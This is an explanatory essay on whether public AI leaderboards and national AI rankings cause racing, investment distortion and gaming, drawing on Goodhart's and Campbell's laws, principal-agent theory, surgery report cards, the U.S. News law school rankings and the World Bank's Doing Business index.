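# Do public AI leaderboards and national AI rankings provoke racing and gaming?

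## How a public ranking changes what it ranks

An artificial intelligence (AI) leaderboard is a public, regularly updated list that ranks AI models by score. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, though some leaderboards count the votes of people who compare two models' answers. A country AI index ranks countries by a single score for AI strength or readiness, which its publisher calculates from many indicators, such as research output and computing capacity.

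Publishers present AI leaderboards and national AI rankings as descriptions of the current situation, but companies and governments may change their behavior because the rankings exist. Critics fear racing, distorted investment and gaming in particular. These are separate outcomes, and proof that one occurs does little to show that the others do.

Racing means speeding up, or cutting care and safety work, to gain or keep a position relative to rivals. A formal model of AI races treats it as trading safety for speed. The evidence for racing is the time between releases, the weeks of testing before each one, and the steps a developer skips when a competitor moves ahead. Investment distortion means shifting spending towards what a ranking counts and away from things of equal or greater value that it does not count. Budgets and hiring records can show the shift, but reasonable people will disagree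 about the value of what lost funding. Gaming means raising a score or rank without a matching rise in the quality behind it. The usual sign is a gap between the score and a second measure that the ranked party could not prepare for.

A company can race without gaming if it rushes out a model that really is better. It can also game a ranking without rushing, for example by spending a year tuning its model to a public test.

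### Reactivity

Sociologists call it reactivity when people or organisations change their behaviour because they are being measured, evaluated or ranked. In their 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity*, based on interviews in American law schools, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder named two mechanisms behind it: the self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration.

A ranking becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy when people make it true by acting on it. Suppose two AI models are equally good, but a leaderboard puts one ahead by a fraction of a point because of which questions happened to be chosen. Customers pick the leader. Its developer takes in more revenue, finds it easier to hire, and a year later may well have the better model, which would make the ranking accurate. Espeland and Sauder point out in their 2009 article *Rating the Rankings* that a tenth of a point on one criterion can change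 a school's overall rank. Administrators know that so small a gap is an artefact of measurement, but they can't safely ignore it because they also know that students and legislators will act on it.

Commensuration means reducing unlike qualities to one number. These qualities have no natural exchange rate, so whoever combines them has to choose one, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose model A scores 90 for programming and 60 for refusing dangerous requests, while model B scores 75 and 80. With equal weights, B leads by 77.5 to 75. If programming carries 70 per cent of the weight, A leads by 81 to 76.5, and B's developer has a reason to improve programming whether or not its users need it. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), object to composite scores in AI oversight on similar grounds. Safety, robustness and fairness do not necessarily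 improve together, and a model can gain sharply on one while getting worse on another without the total showing it.

Ranks are also relative, so one competitor can move up only if another moves down, even though all their scores can rise at once. Espeland and Sauder attribute the intensity of competition among schools to this fact. It is probably the property of rankings that matters most for racing, because a developer whose model is as good as before still drops a place when a rival releases a stronger one.

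### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists came to a related worry through monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing the money supply, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were then taking up monetary targets. Each chose as its target the measure of money whose relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, had been the most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and the property boom and bust. In a recollection reposted on a blog as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Charles Goodhart says he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that countries had picked as targets.

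A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to Goodhart's paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The original wording was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon ...". Goodhart meant this as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people now quote is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open-science terms, traces that version to a 1997 article on auditing in British universities. The name is now used more broadly, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to several distinct ways in which optimising a metric further stops helping or does damage.

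The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying government programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) argued that the more decision-makers use any quantitative social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He did not call for abolishing indicators, and the paper (reprinted as Campbell, 2011) praises psychologists for their willingness to use, critically, measures they knew to be partly biased.

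Under Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target stops predicting what it used to predict. Campbell's law also covers harm to the activity being measured. Gaming therefore falls mainly under Goodhart's law, and distorted investment mainly under Campbell's. Neither law is about speed, so even plentiful evidence of gamed benchmarks does not show that there is a race.

Goodhart also recalls that authorities often want to announce that they have met their targets, so they may not intervene when they notice a regulated party manipulating the outcome. The operator of a popular leaderboard could be similarly tempted to overlook gaming, since its reputation depends on the ranking looking sound.

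An AI model's score can also be wrong without anyone trying to raise it, because the benchmark's questions or answers may be in the model's training data. This is called contamination. According to Gasser and colleagues, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently been included in the training set. Accidental contamination can inflate a score just as gaming can, but it can happen without a leaderboard.

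### Where the effort goes

Both laws describe a pattern without deriving it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) derives it from a model in which a principal, such as an employer, hires an agent who has several tasks, or one task with several sides. The agent chooses how much effort to give each task, written as a list t, and bears a private cost C(t). The principal receives a benefit B(t), but the contract can depend only on noisy signals of effort, x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is random error. In the simplest contract the wage is αᵀx + β, where β is a flat payment and each entry in α is the reward for a one-point rise in the corresponding signal.

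The agent then chooses the efforts that maximise αᵀμ(t) − C(t). The benefit B does not appear in that expression, so what the principal wants affects the agent's choice only to the extent that the paid signals measure it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study the case in which a worker's cost depends only on total effort, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. They show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when a good measure of output exists. More generally, the case for rewarding an activity weakens as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure. Their main illustration is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and spoken expression to drill the tested skills, which would be investment distortion. The article also mentions a case of gaming,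 in which a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to statewide tests to improve a performance rating.

Suppose the agent is an AI developer with 100 engineer-weeks before its next release (all the figures are invented). If it spends *a* weeks on general improvement, the true quality of its model is 10√a, so each further week adds less than the one before. It can also spend *b* weeks on the benchmark itself, practising the question format or searching for the settings that give the highest score. These weeks add 5√b to the score and nothing to quality. The total score is 10√a + 5√b.

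With no leaderboard, the developer spends all 100 weeks on quality. If a leaderboard appears and the developer cares only about its score, it shifts weeks from quality to gaming until an extra week of either would raise the score by the same amount. This happens at 80 weeks on quality and 20 on gaming.

| Situation | Weeks on quality | Weeks on the score | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
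| No leaderboard | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Leaderboard | 80 | 20 | 89 | 112 |
| Leaderboard, tuning twice as productive | 50 | 50 | 71 | 141 |
| Leaderboard, 150 weeks of work in total | 120 | 30 | 110 | 137 |

The leaderboard raises the score by 12 points and lowers quality by 11. If tuning takes less effort relative to real improvement, the developer does more of it and the gap between score and quality widens. The bottom row shows the case where the ranking makes the developer work harder overall. A fifth of the time still goes on tuning, but once total effort passes 125 weeks, the model is better than it would have been without a leaderboard.

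Suppose the developer has an identical rival. If both tune for 20 weeks, both score 112, neither gains a place, and buyers are left with two worse models. If one company alone went back to spending all its time on quality, it would have the better product but rank second.

The analogy with employment is limited because nobody controls the rewards of a public ranking as an employer controls wages. An employer who sees the harm can soften the incentive by paying a flat wage. The publisher of a ranking picks the measure, but the rewards come from many customers, investors and voters who act separately, and if the publisher withdraws the list, someone else's can take its place.

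### The case for rankings

Defenders of rankings count on the extra effort in the table's bottom row. They also argue that rankings inform buyers, who seldom know much about complicated products first-hand. Espeland and Sauder, who are mostly critical of rankings, grant that college rankings give families comparisons they could not otherwise get. They also report supporters' claims that rankings make institutions answerable to outsiders, such as employers and state legislators, and help schools see where they need to improve.

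Much of this carries over to AI. A business that wants to buy access to a model cannot test dozens of them, and an independent list narrows the choice. The list also makes boasting riskier, because a company that advertises the best model in the world has to defend that claim if its model ranks ninth on an independent test.

Better design can reduce the harm. Gasser and colleagues propose replacing the composite score with several measures that constrain one another, and letting each evaluation framework expire unless someone revalidates it. Competition among publishers may help too. Espeland and Sauder find that business schools, which are ranked by about half a dozen prominent media outlets, have more autonomy than law schools, where one magazine's ranking in effect dominates. When rankings disagree, a random drop in one matters less, and a school can build its reputation on the ranking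 that suits it. AI developers also face many rankings, which should weaken the pressure from each, but their freedom to choose which results to advertise has drawbacks for buyers.

### Separating the ranking from the rivalry

AI companies would hurry to win customers, capital and staff even if nobody published a leaderboard, and governments have military and economic reasons to spend on AI regardless of any index. A company that releases a model a week after losing first place may be responding to the ranking, but it may equally be responding to the rival's product or keeping to a date it fixed months earlier. The ranking effect is the part of a change in behaviour that would not have happened if the same rivals had competed without the public ranking, and only this part counts for or against rankings.

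Researchers can't observe the same rivals with and without a public ranking at the same time, so every estimate of a ranking's effect relies on a substitute for the missing case. The easiest method is to compare conduct before and after publication, but this works badly when things were changing anyway, as nearly everything in AI was. Researchers can instead compare ranked parties with unranked ones, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. However, few unranked parties are available, because almost every serious AI developer appears on some leaderboard. One way around this is to compare abilities that a leaderboard tests with abilities it leaves out, within the same company. An experiment that randomly assigns who sees a rank, or whose rank becomes public, would give the firmest answer, but researchers can hardly run one on governments, as they can on a list's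 readers.

### Surgery report cards

A study of American heart surgery shows how even a careful public comparison can invite gaming. In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate among patients who had coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. It gave the rates both raw and adjusted for how ill the patients had been, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published figures for hospitals and surgeons from November 1992. The reports were meant to help patients find the best surgeons and to encourage the others to improve. But surgeons could also lower their death rates by declining patients who were likely to die. Adjusting for illness did not remove this temptation, because a doctor who examines a patient can see risks that a database doesn't record.

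Earlier research, nearly all of it on New York, had found large improvements. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, suspected that those studies had looked at the wrong patients. If surgeons turn away the sickest candidates, deaths among the patients they operate on will fall even if the surgeons' skill doesn't improve.

The study therefore followed two groups of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, using claims records from Medicare, the public insurance programme. One group was nearly 970,000 people who had bypass surgery, mostly as a planned operation for which the surgeon could choose the patient. The other was about 1.77 million people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Because a heart attack is an emergency, patients are nearly always admitted wherever they first arrive, so the report cards could hardly change who was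 in this group. The study used hospital spending on patients in the year before admission as a gauge of how ill they already were.

The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in other states from the change in the two states with report cards. Between 1990 and 1994, prior-year spending on bypass patients fell by 7.0 per cent in New York and Pennsylvania and rose by 0.1 per cent in all other states, a difference of about 7 points. For heart-attack patients, it rose by 8.5 per cent in the two states and by 9.4 per cent elsewhere, a difference of less than one point. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania had begun to operate on healthier patients, although elderly heart patients there had not become noticeably healthier than those in other states. With statistical controls, the estimated fall in severity of illness among bypass patients was smaller, between 3.7 and 5.3 per cent,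 but still clear.

In the heart-attack group, which reflects the effect on patients as a whole, bypass surgery became slightly more common, rising by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1 per cent. The whole increase was among less ill patients. Patients who had been in hospital during the previous year received fewer angioplasties, an alternative to bypass that opens the artery from inside. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points on a base of 9.4 per cent, and their repeat heart attacks by about half a point on a base of 5.5 per cent. One version of the analysis found more deaths among them and another did not. Hospital spending rose by roughly 4 per cent. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done net harm, at least in the short run.

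They also applied the older method to their own data, looking only at patients who had the operation. Deaths within a year then appeared to fall by about one percentage point, close to the improvement reported in the earlier studies. The published figure had improved while sicker heart patients did worse, which is gaming. In a survey that the article cites, 63 per cent of surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates.

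Only two states had such report cards, and both had chosen to have them, so some unrelated change in their hospitals could account for part of the result. Dranove and his co-authors repeated the analysis using only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison, and again allowing for a separate trend in the two states. The harm to sicker patients still appeared in both checks, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant.

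Sicker patients also moved towards teaching hospitals, as one would hope if the report cards were helping them find better care. The data cover at most the first four years of each programme, too short a time for weak surgeons to leave the field or for others to improve their skills. A Healthcare Economist blog post, *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), cites a later paper by Chen and Meinecke as evidence that public report cards bring real improvement as well as patient selection, and argues that unpublished ones give providers less reason for either. This brief second-hand summary cannot overturn the finding of harm, but it is consistent with the idea that publication itself drives the behaviour.

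California and Wisconsin had report cards that gave death rates by illness rather than by operation, so a hospital could not improve its figure simply by refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of a shift in who received surgery in these states, and heart-failure readmissions fell by 0.6 points relative to states without report cards. However, the two states used cruder hospital data, and their report cards may have had little influence.

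## American law schools and the U.S. News ranking

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. Its list puts every school accredited by the American Bar Association (ABA) on a single scale.

In the early 2000s the formula had four parts. Reputation, measured by surveys of legal academics, lawyers and judges, counted for 40 per cent. Selectivity counted for 25 per cent, based mostly on new students' college grades and their scores on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the standard entrance exam. Graduates' success in finding work counted for 20 per cent, and the school's resources for 15. U.S. News set the top school's total at 100 and scaled the others to match. It then ranked the top 50 schools individually and sorted the other 130 or so into three lower tiers.

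The publisher chose these weights, including the 0.75 per cent for volumes in the library. Klein and Hamilton calculated in 1998 that the median LSAT score of the entering class alone could explain 90 per cent of the differences in rank. A dean who wanted a higher rank therefore knew to start by raising that score.

### How schools responded

Espeland and Sauder based their account of how law schools react to the rankings on 136 interviews covering 70 of the roughly 190 accredited schools. They describe schools responding by moving money, redefining jobs and manipulating figures.

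Much of the money went into merit scholarships to attract applicants with high LSAT scores, often at the expense of aid for students who needed it. The ranking's use of the median LSAT score strengthened this incentive. If a school's median is 160, replacing a student who scored 150 with one who scored 158 does nothing for its rank, while replacing a 159 with a 161 may help. Schools also sent expensive brochures to reputation survey respondents. This is a fairly pure form of investment distortion, since sending brochures to professors at other schools doesn't help students learn law.

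Admissions officers gave test scores more weight. Careers staff, who had mostly advised students, now had to raise the employment figure as high as possible, partly by tracking down graduates who had not reported what they were doing. The University of Texas fell from 18th to 29th when 61 graduates did not return their employment surveys. The number of missing surveys does not measure teaching quality, but a fall like that gives a careers office good reason to spend time collecting them.

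The manipulation was often legal. In 2002 the acting president of the Association of American Law Schools listed several tactics. Schools encouraged weak candidates to apply so that they could reject them and look more selective. They kept the first-year class small and filled the remaining places later with good students from other schools. Some gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs in time to be counted as employed. In 2005 *The New York Times* reported that the University of Illinois had claimed $8.78 million of spending on online legal databases, based on their supposed market value, although it had paid a small fraction of that.

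Interviews are good evidence that administrators felt pressure and of how they believed they responded, but weaker evidence of how strong the pressure was. An administrator may blame the ranking for an unpopular decision the school would have made anyway, and law schools competed for able students long before 1990. Some deans also thought the ranking only recorded an order everyone already knew. A minority welcomed it, including one who compared it to *Consumer Reports* on cars and said it had become "harder to pull the wool over people's eyes". In 2003, 178 of 186 deans signed a letter warning applicants about the ranking, though many of their schools kept working to improve their place in it.

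### The value of a higher rank

Deans justified this effort by pointing to applicants. A writer in Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) recalls choosing the highest-ranked law school that offered a place some 30 years ago. To find out how common such behaviour was, Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, combined the rankings with admissions records from 1996 to 2003. They compared each school with itself in other years to remove the influence of lasting traits, such as its location or an old reputation. This was possible because about 68 per cent of the numbered schools changed place in a typical year, mostly through tiny differences in score.

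Among the top 50, they estimated these effects (the right-hand column multiplies them by ten):

| Outcome | One place higher | Ten places higher |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | almost 19 more | about 190 more |
| Share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or above | +0.13 points | +1.3 points |
| Share of applicants the school accepts | −0.2 points | −2 points |
| Share of accepted applicants who enrol | +0.18 points | +1.8 points |

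A change of one place in the ranking had little effect, but schools could move many places in a year. The University of Wisconsin dropped from 23rd to 43rd between the 1996 and 1997 rankings, and its applications then fell by 379, from 1,915 to 1,536. Applications to top-tier schools were falling by about 9 per cent on average, so Wisconsin might have lost about 170 of the 379 without any change in rank. The number of applicants with LSAT scores above 160 fell from 614 to 444.

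The effects were less consistent lower in the ranking. Schools in the top tier drew about 177 more applications than those in the fourth, but the differences among the three lower tiers were not statistically significant. Applications to the University of Akron did rise 8 per cent after it moved from the fourth tier to the third, compared with 5 per cent at schools that stayed in the fourth, a difference of about 30 people.

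The study also tested whether the ranking is self-fulfilling. When the share of applicants with LSAT scores above 160 rose by one percentage point, a school's next rank improved by about half a place. On these figures, a fall of ten places lowers that share by 1.3 points, which in turn worsens the school's next rank by roughly two-thirds of a place. So the feedback loop existed, but its first round had a small effect. Sauder and Lancaster describe the effects as modest and argue that they matter because administrators react to them. Their method also doesn't rule out that a school really improved during those years, for instance by hiring well, which could have both raised its rank and attracted better applicants.

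Two other studies found less evidence that changes in rank matter. Schmalbeck reported in 2001 that a drop in rank did not lower a school's score in the following year's reputation survey, which fits the deans' view that the order of schools is settled. Frye and Ryan (2025), in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, compared changes in rank with changes in students' preferences a year later. They found at best a very weak positive correlation, and often a slightly negative one. They conclude that applicants now get their information elsewhere and that schools can safely ignore the list.

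Applicants may well have changed since 2003, because they have far more data to consult. But the two results conflict less than they seem to. Effects as small as those in the table would be hard to detect with a simple correlation. Frye and Ryan also favour judging a school's appeal by the grades and test scores of the students who enrol. A school that has dropped in the ranking can keep those up by offering bigger scholarships, in which case the ranking would still be costing it money.

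### False figures and their penalties

Some schools lied about their data. In February 2011, Villanova University disclosed that its law school had knowingly reported false admissions figures. The ABA found that the school had intentionally inflated its students' LSAT scores and college grades for several years, and publicly censured it that August. The school had to display the censure on its website and accept an outside compliance monitor, but it paid no fine and kept its accreditation. The ABA gave the school credit for reporting itself.

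An inquiry commissioned by the University of Illinois found that its law school had reported false figures for six of the ten entering classes examined. For the class due to graduate in 2014, the school had announced a median LSAT score of 168 when the real median was 163. The inquiry blamed a single admissions dean, who resigned. In July 2012 the ABA censured the school and fined it $250,000.

It is hard to say how far the ranking caused these frauds. The ranking raised the reward for inflating medians, but admissions offices would have had some reason to inflate them even without U.S. News, because applicants could see the same figures in an official guide to law schools.

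The penalties for misreporting data came from the accreditor, the American Bar Association (ABA). Muller (2023), in *Law School Rankings and Federal Policies Regarding Disclosure About Affordability*, notes that a law school risks essentially nothing material by misleading U.S. News, whereas lying to the ABA can bring fines, censure and a threat to its accreditation. The risk of these penalties seems to have deterred schools. A speaker on a podcast from the admissions firm Spivey Consulting could not think of a law school scandal over median scores since the ABA began cracking down, though that is only an impression.

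Not all schools in other fields report to such a strict accreditor. The University of Southern California's (USC) Rossier School of Education runs online degrees and ranked near the top of the U.S. News list for its field. In 2022 USC hired the law firm Jones Day to examine whether Rossier had reported figures only for its selective PhD programme, omitting its other doctoral students. Jones Day's *School of Education Rankings Data Reporting Investigation* (2022) found that the school had misreported doctoral data from at least 2013 to 2021. Rossier's dean, Pedro Noguera, acknowledged several years of inaccurate reporting on research and enrolment and withdrew the school from the ranking. According to the Los Angeles Times' *USC education school omitted key data for U.S. News & World Report* (2022), a presentation had alerted Noguera to missing data in early 2021, about six months after he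 became dean. The presentation mentioned a lawsuit over similar conduct at Temple University's business school, whose former dean later received a prison sentence for fraud.

Former students sued USC in December 2022, alleging that the university and 2U, a company it had hired to recruit students, "aggressively advertised" a fraudulent rank to fill online courses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit against USC education school alleges fraud* (2022). Their central claim, according to BestColleges' *USC and 2U Sued for Alleged U.S. News Rankings Fraud*, is that USC's education school, Rossier, rose from 38th in the 2009 ranking to 10th in 2018 after it began to leave out most of its doctoral students. A federal judge let the case proceed as a class action, and in July 2025 an appeals court refused to hear USC's challenge to that decision, according to Student Defense's *Ninth Circuit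 Denies USC's Petition to Appeal Class Certification* (2025), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

The trial, on behalf of more than 2,000 former students, is due to open in Los Angeles on 8 December 2026. The jury must decide whether the misreporting cost the students money, and USC denies that it harmed them (Farrington, 2026, *USC Heads To Trial Over Claims It Faked Rankings*). So the dispute is partly about whether these students would have enrolled, or paid as much, if Rossier's ranking had been based on accurate data.

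### The boycott of 2022–23

In November 2022 Yale Law School announced that it would stop giving data to U.S. News, and Harvard followed within hours. The Harvard Crimson's *Rejecting the Rankings* quotes Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, calling the rankings "profoundly flawed" because they discouraged support for public-interest careers and need-based aid. For example, the formula counted graduates' debts but ignored school programmes that help graduates in low-paid public work repay them. Dozens of schools joined the boycott. Schools could not leave the ranking, so those boycotting it only stopped filling in the magazine's statistical survey.

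Two admissions consultants questioned the motives for the boycott. Dan Lee described it to The Harvard Crimson as collective bargaining over the ranking formula, and Bari Norman said that the top schools could have admitted students with lower scores and accepted a worse rank. Yale and Harvard, which led the boycott, also had the least reason to complain about the pressure to spend scholarship money on high scorers, because they had resisted it. ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* reports that they were the only two law schools that gave aid based purely on need.

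U.S. News kept ranking all the law schools. It stopped using data that only the schools could supply and relied much more on data the American Bar Association requires them to publish. It also changed the weights, cutting the LSAT's from 11.25 to 5 per cent and that of undergraduate grades from 8.75 to 4 per cent.

| Part of the formula | Early 2000s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
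| Selectivity | 25% | 10% |
| Employment and bar exam results | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

The change closed off some gaming by removing spending per student, the item behind the $8.78 million claim, from the formula. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law professors' blog, notes that schools could easily manipulate this figure because they never reported it to the ABA. Applicants also lost information. Muller notes that U.S. News could no longer publish the average debt of each school's graduates once schools stopped volunteering it.

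### Conduct under the new formula

There is little sign that law schools eased their pursuit of high test scores after the LSAT lost more than half its weight in the ranking formula, which suggests that the formula was not their main reason for it. In autumn 2024, median scores were unchanged at 103 law schools and higher at 60, according to Spivey Consulting's *New Law School Admissions Data from the 2024 ABA-Required 509 Disclosures* (2024), leaving about one school in six with a lower median. Medians also depend on the strength of that year's applicants, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Financial aid has been slow to change as well. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT, still describes it as heavily tipped towards merit, and an official it quotes attributes this largely to schools' wish to raise their average scores and grades. Schools are only beginning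 to discuss moving some of that money to students in need, apparently because of coming changes in student finance.

One explanation is that 5 per cent is still enough to matter. Muller observes on the blog Excess of Democracy (2024) that schools near the top are now so tightly bunched that even small differences in LSAT percentile can be important. Another explanation is that employers care about scores whatever U.S. News does. According to a column from the legal news site Above the Law, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Law School Boycotts Made the U.S. News Rankings a Joke*, big firms now make offers before students have their first-semester grades, so they have to judge students by their school's admissions standards. To the extent that employers are the reason, schools seek high scorers because of ordinary rivalry and would continue to do so without the ranking.

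The new formula also gives schools new incentives to game it. Higher Ed Dive reported in January 2023 that U.S. News would give more credit for graduates in fellowships funded by their own school and for those who pursue another degree. This addressed the complaint about public-interest careers, but a school can create fellowships itself, much as schools once hired their unemployed graduates to raise their employment figures. Muller asked on Excess of Democracy whether the number of such positions would increase.

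The boycott has shrunk but continues. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) lists 62 boycotting schools for the first edition after the boycott began, 53 for the next and 41 for the one after that. For the 2026 ranking, 157 of 198 schools answered the survey, according to ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* (2026), which again leaves 41. Most of the schools that returned were outside the top group, while Yale, Harvard and Stanford were still on the 2025 list. Boycotting does little harm to a famous school, since U.S. News can rank it from public data. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) reports that the University of Pennsylvania's law school ranked fourth in the fourth year since it announced that it would stop submitting data. But boycotting schools lose their influence on the reputation survey, because U.S. News discards their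 ratings of other schools (FindLaw, 2026).

Law schools' ranks now change more from year to year. In April 2026 Stanford took first place alone, and Yale, which had held or shared it since 1990, tied for second with Chicago. Two schools rose 22 places in one year. The Volokh Conspiracy attributes the larger changes to the weight on employment and other results that vary from year to year. Frye and Ryan suspect that U.S. News made its ranks less stable so that law schools would keep caring about them. The loss of the schools' private data is a simpler explanation for at least part of the change, though it did not determine the new weights.

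In a 2026 survey by the test-preparation company Kaplan, 58 per cent of law school admissions officers said the ranking had lost some of its prestige over the last couple of years, compared with 62 per cent in 2025 and 51 per cent in 2023. But they still watch it, and Above the Law (2026) describes admissions officers who joke that they stay up past midnight on the day of publication, because by sunrise their inboxes will be full of messages from colleagues and law school leaders.

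## The World Bank's Doing Business index

From 2003 to 2019 the World Bank, a development lender owned by its member governments, published an annual report called *Doing Business*. It scored countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized company, and from 2006 it ranked them. Unlike U.S. News, the Bank wanted its ranking to lead governments to reform their laws.

### What the index scored

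The last edition covered 190 countries and ten areas of regulation, including starting a company, getting a construction permit, obtaining credit and paying taxes. The Bank sent lawyers, accountants and other professionals questionnaires about standard hypothetical cases. For construction permits, the case was a warehouse with fixed specifications, usually in the country's largest business city. The standard cases let the Bank compare countries at a tolerable cost, but most answers described the law as written, for one kind of project in one or two cities.

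*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, reports that 62.5 per cent of the index's weight went to measures for which a lower number is better, such as days, fees and procedures. The presence of particular laws or institutions carried 25.6 per cent, and results observed in practice only 11.9 per cent. In *Chart of the Week #3*, a post for the think tank Center for Global Development, Sandefur and Wadhwa object that the index counted the burdens of regulation and none of the benefits. On this view, a corporate tax could only hurt a country's score, whatever the government did with the money.

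### Why the Bank published ranks

Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, trace how the Bank came to rank countries. It put its first data online in 2002 without ranks. The 2005 report listed the twenty best countries and the worst performers, and the 2006 report ranked all the countries. Bank staff argued in 2005 that a single rank creates pressure to reform because politicians and journalists easily understand it. As in sports, they wrote, "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

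The Bank could already influence governments through loans and technical advice. A public rank added pressure from investors and voters, who could now see how a country compared with its neighbours. Within a year, leaders of several countries, including Algeria, Malawi and Mali, had reportedly asked the Bank for specific advice on improving their rank. Governments, like law schools, also faced one dominant list. Between 2010 and 2017, the index received more media mentions than seven similar indices combined.

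Many governments set a target rank, as some now do for AI. Doshi and colleagues collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials from 26 countries on the index. In half of these countries, officials had publicly committed to a particular rank. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, wanted the country to rise from 120th in 2011 to 50th in 2015 and 20th in 2018.

### Did the ranking speed up reform?

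By 2015 more than 50 governments had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues compared these countries with the rest:

| Measure | With a reform committee | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year, 2007–2014 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank, 2007–2014 | up 11 places | down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

The two groups had been similar in income, growth, borrowing from the Bank and initial rank. But governments chose whether to have a committee, and those keenest on deregulation were presumably more likely to want one. The researchers also had no start dates for the committees, so some may have been set up after the reforms they seem to explain.

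The last row is stronger evidence, because general enthusiasm for reform would not obviously make each reform worth more places. Doshi and colleagues infer that the committees picked reforms for their effect on the rank. Governments could get help with this from the Bank. In February 2008, Albania asked the Bank's reform unit to review a draft law protecting investors, and enacted the law a month later. However, the committees may also have produced more thorough reforms, which could explain the same result because the count treats large and small reforms alike.

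The study tried to isolate the effect of publication by testing whether four measures of how hard it is to start a company fell faster in 134 countries once the full ranking appeared in 2006. The measures were the number of days and procedures, the cost and the minimum capital required. All four were lower from 2006 onwards, with controls for each country's lasting traits, its economy and the previous year's value.

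But all four were already falling. Once the model included a steady time trend, the break at 2006 remained only for procedures and cost. In a given year, procedures were about 2 per cent lower, and costs about 5 per cent lower, than expected from the trend and the previous year's level. Both estimates are statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The researchers call the effects modest and point out that the Bank had introduced its scores and partial lists gradually, which would make any break harder to detect. That is reasonable, but every country entered the full ranking at the same time, so there was no unranked group for comparison.

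### What a rank does to investors

Governments said they wanted a better rank to attract investment. Countries with good ranks do attract more foreign investment, but they may simply be better places to invest. To isolate the effect of the rank, Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals, all with more than five years in the industry. Each read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy: growth of 7 per cent, inflation of 6 per cent, unemployment of 10 per cent and income per head of $6,000. One group received only these facts, a second also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, and a third read that it ranked 130th. The four figures and the rank of 130th were India's, and 30th was the Indian government's target.

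Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend investing, on a scale from one to seven. Those who saw a rank of 30 gave ratings 1.13 points higher than those who saw a rank of 130. Almost all of this difference came from the bad rank. Compared with seeing no rank, seeing a rank of 130 lowered the rating by 0.98 points, while seeing a rank of 30 raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.15. With controls for the investors' backgrounds, the effect of the 130 rank shrank to 0.59 points and was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

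Participants were randomly assigned to see different ranks, so this is the study's strongest evidence that a rank can change opinions when the economic facts stay the same. It is weaker evidence about real investment, because participants had only four other facts, risked no money, and may reasonably have treated the rank as a clue to conditions they couldn't otherwise see. The experiment also compared ranks 100 places apart, while governments celebrated gains of ten or twenty places.

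A companion experiment gives more direct evidence about racing. The researchers told members of the Indian public that India ranked 130th, and varied what they said about China's rank. People who were told that China ranked high thought India's own rank mattered more and gave greater priority to improving the business climate. The comparison with a rival produced this effect, since India's rank was the same in both versions.

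### Rules on paper

A government could raise its ranking by changing the law, even if companies noticed no difference. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the index with the Bank's Enterprise Surveys, which ask managers how long things like permits and imports actually took. It found that the times based on the law predicted very little about what firms experienced.

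*Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from that work. According to Doing Business, getting a construction permit in India in 2014 should have taken about 180 days. Firms that had obtained one reported an average of 33 days, with answers ranging from one day to 365. Where officials can't or won't enforce strict rules, a firm's wait depends on its connections, or on whether it pays a bribe or hires a fixer.

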